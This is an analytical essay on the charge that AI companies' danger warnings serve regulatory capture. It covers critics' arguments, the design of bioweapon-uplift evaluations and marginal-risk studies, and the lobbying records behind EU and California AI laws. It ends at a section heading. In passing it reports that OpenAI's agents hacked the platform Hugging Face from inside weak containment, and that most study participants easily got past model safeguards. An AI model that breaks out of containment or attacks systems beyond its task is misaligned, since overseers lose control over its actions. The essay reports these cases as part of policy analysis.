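# The charge that AI companies' danger warnings are a bid for regulatory capture

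## What accelerationists and open-source advocates allege

Critics who make the capture charge claim that leading AI companies warn about the dangers of their own technology to win rules that keep out competitors, or that the warnings help produce such rules regardless of what the companies intend. Most of these critics are investors, founders and researchers who want AI built faster or shared more freely. Their main targets are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

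Economists described regulatory capture long before there was an AI industry. It happens when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it governs, or that industry's largest firms, instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries seek out regulation and use it to control who may enter their market. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission official, described the coalitions behind such rules, using the example of the law that closes liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that benefits the bootleggers.

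In AI, the competitors at issue are often the makers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters ("weights") and run or modify the model, and its maker cannot recall it. A closed model runs only through its maker's service, so the maker can monitor use and cut off customers. Proposals to regulate either kind rely heavily on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as hacking or making a biological weapon.

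The dispute took its current form in the spring of 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two weeks later Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the three had signed that March's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

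### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), replied within days. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he stood to lose from rules that burden them. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) begins with the history of moral panics. He writes that new technologies from electric light to the internet have set off such panics, and that although some technologies did have bad results, a panic inflates real concerns until nobody can think clearly about them. He then applies Yandle's two groups to Prohibition instead of Sunday closing.

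Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right", because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical operators who know how to shape a law once public alarm has made one inevitable.

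Because of that last step, showing that a particular scientist is honest, or even that the scientist's fears are well founded, does not refute the argument. But the argument also applies to any rule that both sincere people and large firms support, including food safety law, so Andreessen needs some reason to expect the bootleggers to win this time. His one example is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks co-opted the law Congress passed, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and are now much larger.

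The case is weaker than he makes it sound. Part of the large banks' growth came before the Act, when JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008 and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia the same year. The large banks also lobbied against much of the Act. Compliance costs do weigh more on small firms than on large ones, and that part of the analogy applies to AI, but it does not establish that the large banks wanted the law or wrote it.

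Andreessen concedes that it isn't enough to identify the actors and attack their motives, and says the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He argues that the fear of extinction rests on a category error. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, he writes, and it has no goals because it is not alive. He also calls the fear unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was getting close. Those are fair questions to put to someone who wants a law, and AI companies try to answer the last one mainly through dangerous-capability evaluations.

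Andreessen then returns to motives anyway. He suggests that some of the people building AI confess guilt as a way of claiming importance. He also says that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that parts of the movement resemble a cult. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, objected that one link offered as evidence of people "paid to attack AI" leads to Stanford researchers who had reported benefits as well as dangers. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen, who grows richer as AI succeeds, never turns the same suspicion on himself. Dismissing everyone with a financial stake would rule out Andreessen as well as the safety researchers, and would leave nobody in the dispute to listen to.

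In a less noticed part of the essay, Andreessen accepts one of the five feared risks he discusses, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. His examples include hacking the Pentagon and creating a bioweapon. His remedy is to enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defence. He wants large companies and start-ups to build as fast as they can, with no government-protected cartel and "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He therefore accepts that misuse, the danger companies most often cite when they worry about open weights, is a real risk, but he disagrees with them about the remedy.

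### The posts of October 2023

Yann LeCun directed the charge at individuals. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a direct interest in keeping open release legal because it was giving away the weights of its Llama models.

The exchange, which the news site DailyAI reproduces, began on 29 October, three days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the March pause letter, thanked Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen for taking extinction seriously. He wrote that arguments from Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Altman and others "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying"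 and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", while Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those who wanted a ban on open research. Two days later LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were helping such people "inadvertently". These two groups match Yandle's, though LeCun did not use Yandle's labels.

He feared the political consequences of regulation as much as the commercial ones. If regulation killed open-source AI, he argued, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the platforms through which people get their information, and so "people's entire digital diet". He asked what that would do to democracy and cultural diversity.

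On 1 November LeCun wrote that regulating products is fine, and necessary where lives depend on them, as with driving assistance. He objected to regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". Two days earlier President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation. But releasing a powerful open-weight model fits both of LeCun's categories. The laboratory is publishing research, but it is also giving everybody who downloads the model a finished product, which it can't take back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Much of the later dispute is about whether regulation should treat such a release as research or as a product.

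Andrew Ng went further than LeCun on one point. Ng co-founded Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and by 2023 ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Andreessen had instead accused the companies of exploiting a fear that others sincerely held. DailyAI set Ng's remark beside a leaked Google memo from earlier that year, whose writer warned that open-source developers were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. The memo is decent evidence that people inside a large company saw open source as a commercial threat, but it contains no plan to answer that threat by frightening legislators, and Ng's claim requires such a plan.

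Hinton, who had left Google that May, replied to Ng that he had left so he could speak freely about the existential threat, and that his departure was a data point that did not fit a big-tech conspiracy. This is a good answer to Ng but a weak one to LeCun, who had already counted Hinton among the sincere. Tegmark's list of names has the same strength and limit. Alan Turing worried about machines taking control decades before AI companies existed, so the companies did not invent the idea, though they may still find it useful.

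Hassabis is the only accused executive whose reply DailyAI reports. He told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He listed misinformation and other near-term harms, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term risks of more general AI, and said that discussion of how to regulate superintelligent systems should start early. His denial is weak evidence either way, because an executive seeking regulatory capture would have said much the same.

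### Effective accelerationism and the open-source camp

Accelerationists in this dispute hold that AI should advance as fast as possible with few legal restraints. The best-known group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, supports fast technological growth and opposes central control of AI. Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out its doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up.

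They start from thermodynamics. They argue that life is matter that has become good at capturing and using energy, that civilisations and markets extend this process, and that greater intelligence speeds it up. In their view, people should therefore go along with what the two call the "will of the universe" and stop trying to steer growth from above. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that future minds need not be human. Even a reader who accepts the physics may question why people would have a duty to further a natural tendency.

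Verdon told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that the danger to fear was AI power concentrated in a few hands, and that competition would do more than a regulator to weed out unreliable systems. This view leads easily to the capture charge, since fear of AI is the obvious tool for anyone who wants to concentrate that power.

Open-source advocates make the charge for a different reason. They are concerned with who may hold and modify the models, which is a separate issue from the speed of progress. An e/acc supporter can back a closed laboratory that races ahead, while an open-source advocate can accept slow progress as long as the weights are released. LeCun belongs with the open-source advocates. He accepts rules on products, and in April 2023 he called the idea of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent machine dooms humanity the minute someone turns it on, "preposterously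 stupid". The e/acc founders look forward to superhuman successors. Andreessen supports both causes. In his 2023 plan he asks for maximum speed and unrestricted open source, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints".

### From the White House to LeCun's latest posts

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had written that he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it, and had compared today's systems to a mysterious creature that people would prefer to think of as a simple machine. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state AI laws that he said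 was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company. Sacks had interests of his own, since he came from venture capital and served an administration that wanted to stop the states from regulating AI. In November LeCun made the same accusation about an Anthropic report on AI-run cyber-espionage.

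In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the accusations grew louder. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chip sales depend on AI companies continuing to expand. He put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and said that executives who talk about one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

LeCun, who had by then left Meta and started his own company, AMI Labs, took a different view of Amodei's state of mind, telling Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, "I think he's completely deluded." Later in the interview he called Amodei "crazy". He said that followers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk, suffered from "paranoia", and that Amodei was closer to them than he admitted. He called Amodei and Altman's public warnings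 that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and said they were bad for the whole industry.

Seven weeks later, on 22 November, LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" ever since GPT-2 in order to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. GPT-2 was the language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 as too dangerous to release, when Amodei was one of its research leaders. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun called the attitude "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire banning the Arabic printing press. Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public three days before LeCun's post. The post that provoked him included a video of Amodei warning Congress that nobody can monitor or withdraw a model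 once its weights are out. The hearing took place on 25 July 2023, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

The two statements appear to conflict. In October LeCun had in effect put Amodei with the Baptists by calling him deluded, since a deluded man believes his own warnings. Hyping dangers for seven years to get his competitors outlawed would make him a bootlegger. The remark about marketing is easier to reconcile, because a message can repel the public and still persuade legislators.

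One reading reconciles them. Censors often believe the doctrine they protect. Amodei might likewise sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that only a few careful people should have it, and stress the danger because it supports that arrangement. LeCun's comment in the same thread about "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself" suggests he has something like this in mind. But on this reading Amodei is not lying or acting mainly for profit, so it has little in common with the scheme that Ng described. LeCun has been more consistent about access than about motive. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he also used the printing-press comparison against the US government's decision to block foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models, even though Anthropic was the company losing customers.

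### Motive, effect and evidence

People who make the capture charge tend to run together three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

One allegation is that the companies exaggerate the danger on purpose, and Ng and Sacks say this outright. Another version is that the warnings are meant as publicity. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) mentions both, predicting that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Neither accusation nor denial can settle what he privately believes. Internal documents would help, and so would cases in which a company made a real sacrifice because of a danger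 it had described.

The claim about effect is that the rules the companies want would entrench them, whatever their motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to the industry regulating itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read that as an admission that the plan would keep the leading companies ahead, though a defender can answer that no company would agree to a plan that sacrificed its commercial advantage.

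Whether a rule favors the leading AI companies depends on its details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A limit on how fast every company may advance would keep the leader ahead, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability would let the others catch up. Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", Amodei wrote in July 2026, and by Faisal's account, the company asks for mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, both open and closed. Such testing would not make open models illegal, but a law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would rule out open release without mentioning it. Amodei himself wrote that a US ban on Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal", in a passage quoted in The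 Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

The remaining claim is that the companies' warnings, and the tests they cite, give the public little information about real danger. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is one version of this claim. Another is LeCun's response to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them inside badly designed containment. Whether he is right doesn't depend on what Amodei wants from Congress. Companies that sell AI have good reason to talk about its dangers, but the way to find out whether those dangers are real is to examine the systems themselves.

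## Why they say dangerous-capability tests prove little

AI companies answer Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis with capability thresholds. A developer names in advance something its models must not be able to do, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model can do it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published such frameworks, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues' 2026 paper *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). For biological weapons, the companies usually test a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, which is that a person with little scientific training can get materially further with the model than with public tools alone.

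Such tests only partly meet Andreessen's demand, which was about machines destroying humanity on their own rather than people misusing them. But the companies argue against open weights mostly because of misuse, so the capture charge depends a good deal on how sound these tests are.

Open-source advocates reply that many of the tests are badly designed and that outsiders can't check the rest. Their best point is that a test needs a comparison group. If a class of students with a chatbot works out how someone might make a dangerous virus, the result means little until a similar class has tried with a search engine, because the chatbot may only have repeated what the students could have looked up. Without that comparison, nobody can measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, books and existing tools.

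Companies also keep much of their data private. In 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than the internet alone would. It did not publish the measurements behind that judgment. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of what a model got right could also serve as instructions. Still, Gupta and colleagues cite a review that checked the companies' model reports against a common standard for chemical and biological testing and found that none met it.

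Finally, the company that chooses the questions and interprets the answers has money at stake. Open-source advocates tend to assume that this pushes it towards finding its models dangerous, but a company about to release a model also has a reason to find it safe. Some developers of open-weight models run these tests too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, and includes evaluations by the outside security firms Gray Swan and Irregular.

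### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of what a good test would need. It sets out six steps for judging whether releasing an open model adds danger. Kapoor and colleagues see large benefits in open models, with caveats.

To assess the risk of scam email, for example, an analyst would first specify the threat, such as criminals using an open model to write personalised messages. The analyst would next estimate how much of this crime happens without open models and list existing defences, such as spam filters and staff training. After that, the analyst would look for evidence that the model makes things worse, such as by fooling more people per dollar spent. The analyst would then consider how hard the added risk is to defend against, since a filter may catch a machine-written message as easily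 as a human one. Finally, the analyst would state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this scheme to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology. They also found that researchers who seemed to disagree had often studied different steps of the scheme and made different assumptions.

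How much risk a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises a related policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others recommend comparing open models with either closed models or older technologies. An open model might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with a closed chatbot whose safeguards are easy to get around. The baseline also changes as models are released. Once one capable open model is on the internet, the next adds little risk, and a long run of releases could each pass a marginal-risk test while the total danger rose considerably. Measuring marginal risk is a good way to expose a weak argument for restricting a particular model, but governments can't use it to decide how much total risk to accept.

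### A review of the evidence on bioterrorism

In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn, who feared a ban on open models, had already applied much the same standard to a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, and gave biological weapons as one reason. 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk they could find in the paper.

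In the review, 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle. The first condition matters because nobody would restrict a chatbot for repeating an encyclopaedia's entry on gunpowder. On the second, 1a3orn suggested that the main obstacle to making nuclear weapons is probably refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

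According to 1a3orn, none of the citations met both tests. Several led to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, including Amodei's testimony to Congress, that gave conclusions without the underlying data. One led to an essay on possible misuse whose author called the risks "still largely speculative". The only experiment was a classroom exercise in which three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers, but no group tried the same task with a search engine. Other policy papers also cited the exercise, and a surprising number of citation trails ended there.

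While 1a3orn was writing, some of the same researchers released a more ambitious study. Several worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks and builds biological tests for AI. The researchers recruited people with college to graduate-level knowledge of biology and asked them to play attackers trying to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. Each participant put openly malicious questions to the ordinary version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and to a version that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards and had also trained on virology papers. The ordinary version usually refused, while the modified one helped participants with several of the necessary steps, but not all.

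This design does include a relevant comparison, since anyone who downloads an open model can strip out its safeguards in the same way. But it measures what the safeguards blocked, not what the model adds to what people can already find on the internet, and the researchers had themselves found all the steps in published sources. 1a3orn also objected that, after critics complained about the virology training, the researchers revised the paper to say the training had made no real difference, without reporting an experiment that compared the model with and without it.

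Two of the experimenters replied in public. One agreed that a search-engine control group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The same experimenter accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. Both said they were concerned about future models, which would act less like a library and more like a cheap private tutor. The experimenter who had made the concessions invited sceptics to bet that AI would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and asked why weapons should be different if they wouldn't take the bet.

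The challenge is fair, but it rests on a forecast that the experiment did nothing to support. 1a3orn answered that most useful laboratory questions sound innocent, so closed models would answer them too. This is a good point about single questions, but it applies less well to a company that can watch one customer's questions over several months and close the account.

1a3orn's wider accusation, that Open Philanthropy might have got the conclusions it paid for, is less secure. The foundation, which is concerned about AI risk, had helped fund much of the cited work, giving about $1.4 million to SecureBio and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. But an honest oversight that later authors repeated would also explain the pattern. Readers pointed out that the foundation had also funded work playing down AI's contribution to biological risk, and that the policy paper explicitly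 said it was not calling existing models too risky. 1a3orn had treated the paper as representative because AI policy researchers had praised it, but those researchers were its co-authors.

### What controlled studies have found since

Trials with the missing comparison groups followed within months, and Gupta and colleagues summarise the early ones. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI ran a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4, and found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results supported the sceptics at the time. But RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so its trial is evidence only about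 models from that period.

By 2025 models were doing far better on written tests. That spring, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's new set of practical virology problems, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers longer tasks in which AI agents use biological software and laboratory robots. The agents matched or beat a baseline drawn from 175 hours of work by human experts.

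A model's high test score doesn't show that a novice could get similar results by using it, so Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices working with AI. The researchers are mainly at SecureBio and at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Ten alternated between having AI and having only the internet, while the other 47 stayed in one condition. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so "four times as accurate" slightly overstates the improvement. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

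Two details bear on the dispute over open models. Both groups did about equally well on a long design problem for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result harder to interpret, but it fits the idea that much of AI's help comes from finding the right source. Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. If closed models' safeguards were that weak in 2025, open models added less danger relative to closed ones than their critics supposed.

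The results were different for physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus. Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The result gives little support to the AI companies' warnings, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading companies set up, helped pay for the trial.

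The trial gives the sceptics only limited support. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and a later pooled analysis estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

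Many people took the trial as proof of a "tacit knowledge" barrier, the hands-on skill that text can't convey. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, dispute this in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) then re-examined the trial's records with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and by 2026 newer models no longer made several of those mistakes. The people they misled might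 have failed at the bench anyway, so the suggestion that today's models would help more remains untested until someone repeats the trial.

Amazon, which sells its own models, ran the largest planning study (Gupta and colleagues) with specialists at Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants drew up attack plans with either an unreleased model or a search engine, and expert graders scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the improvement for radiological weapons met that threshold, and biology gave the least cause for concern. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer reached the threshold.

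The graders had also rated the model's teaching, which met the study's standard for expert-level instruction in all four fields. A test without a control group would therefore have suggested danger in all four, while the comparison with a search engine supported concern in only one. This strongly supports 1a3orn's complaint, although nobody tried to carry out the plans, and expert graders can misjudge what would work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

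### What an interested party's warning is worth

A warning from a company that profits from alarm can still be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the company is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't.

In this invented example, a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). The model's maker tends to exaggerate. It warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, so a warning is 1.5 times as likely when a model is dangerous. After a warning, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio and converts the result back into a probability. The table adds an outside test with a ratio of 9, such as one that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

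| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 0.25 | 20% |
| The company warns | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The company warns and the outside test is positive | 1.5 × 9 | 3.375 | 77% |
| The outside test alone is positive | 9 | 2.25 | 69% |
| A company that always warns does so again | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The exaggerating company gives no warning | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 6% |

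A company's motive to exaggerate weakens its warning but does not refute it, and outside testing provides most of the evidence. Warnings from a company that always issues them are uninformative. OpenAI and Anthropic do not always warn, since both reported weak or null results from biological trials in 2024, according to a summary by Gupta and colleagues.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the company's warning and the test result are independent once we know whether the model is dangerous. In practice, the two signals often overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic use tasks from *ABC-Bench* in their own model reports, so a flaw in those tasks could mislead both the company and an outside reader. If an outside test merely repeated the company's, belief would stay at 27%.

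The same arithmetic applies to reassuring results. By Hong and colleagues' own figures, their trial had a 64% chance of finding no significant difference even if AI doubled the odds of success, and about a 95% chance if AI made no difference. Taken simply as a pass or fail, the null result is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the odds, which makes it as weak a piece of evidence as the invented company's warning.

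A badly designed test is weak evidence even if the researchers are sincere. The students in the classroom exercise would probably have got useful answers from their chatbots whether or not a search engine would have served them just as well, so the exercise could hardly show whether the chatbots gave them any extra help. For the same reason, the public would learn less about a model from proof that Amodei believes what he says than from one well-designed test by someone he doesn't pay.

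## Have the warnings benefited the companies that issued them?

So far the leading AI companies have not turned their warnings into a law that shuts out their rivals. The laws they have backed put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, and the models that the US government forced off the market in June 2026 were Anthropic's. There is better evidence that some of these companies worked to keep regulation weak, which can also be a form of capture, though not the one their critics allege.

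### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard for showing regulatory capture. An investigator must say what the public interest required and show that a rule moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. A rule that happens to suit a large company isn't enough, and neither is a company's wish for a rule nobody enacts. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed.

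In AI, the hardest part is deciding what the public interest requires. If the next models could help a novice start an epidemic, an expensive testing rule might serve the public even if it drove some start-ups out of business; otherwise, it would mostly be a barrier to entry. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether a given law is capture, even when they agree on who lobbied for it.

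Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts most often named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials think about, as a channel of industry influence (15 of the 17 interviews). Direct advocacy came next (13), followed by influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). A public warning about extinction is a clear example of agenda-setting, so the warnings could shape policy even if no company drafted any of it. But the experts worried mainly that industry would get weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These are the opinions of a small group, and they don't measure what companies achieved.

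### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023, the month he urged the Senate to require licensing for AI, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. In June, Billy Perrigo of *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the bill. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, the company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The high-risk label would have brought strict legal duties. The European Parliament's June 2023 text did not apply it to all general-purpose systems.

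OpenAI wrote the paper months before Altman's testimony, so it doesn't prove that he was saying one thing while his staff did another. OpenAI got part of the lighter regulation it wanted for itself in the final Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers every provider of general-purpose models and adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

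State Senator Scott Wiener then wrote two California bills. SB 1047 (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. Cheaper models were exempt unless they were costly modifications of covered ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers above the same computing threshold to disclose safety information and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

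| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch |
| Google | Opposed it | Belonged to trade groups that opposed it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch, then called it a positive step |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticised it as a burden on start-ups |

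OpenAI's opposition counts against a simple capture story, but less than it first appears to, because both bills spared small developers. A company that wanted to shut out start-ups therefore had little reason to support them. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. A sceptic can answer that asking Congress for a licensing system carries no risk while Congress is unlikely to create one, and that the bills a company opposes are better evidence of what it wants.

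Anthropic's record is mixed. Before it came around to SB 1047, it asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator and most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, so Anthropic had real influence over the bill, but the changes eased the burden on every developer the bill covered. Anthropic had to change little to comply with SB 53, which it supported, because it already published the kind of safety framework the law requires. If the capture charge were true, one would expect a company to support rules it already follows. But the result is hard to call capture, because the law puts its heaviest duties on companies above a revenue threshold, which can all afford them.

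Meta and Andreessen Horowitz objected more specifically that SB 1047 could hold the maker of an open model responsible for what other people did with modified copies. An exemption based on training cost does not help a large developer that gives its weights away. The same problem arose again in 2026.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two companies backed different versions of a Massachusetts frontier safety bill that summer. Anthropic's preferred version required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. If the two were working together to keep out competitors through regulation, they disagreed about how strict it should be.

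By then the heads of all three leading laboratories had published plans for federal or international oversight, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that could block a release immediately. Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government. Altman preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. All three plans would apply only to the most capable models. Hassabis' plan looks the most exposed to capture, because the companies would fund the body that judged them. Amodei's would give the companies less control, but Anthropic could still survive a slow or costly approval process more easily than a small laboratory near the frontier could.

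### The export controls of June 2026

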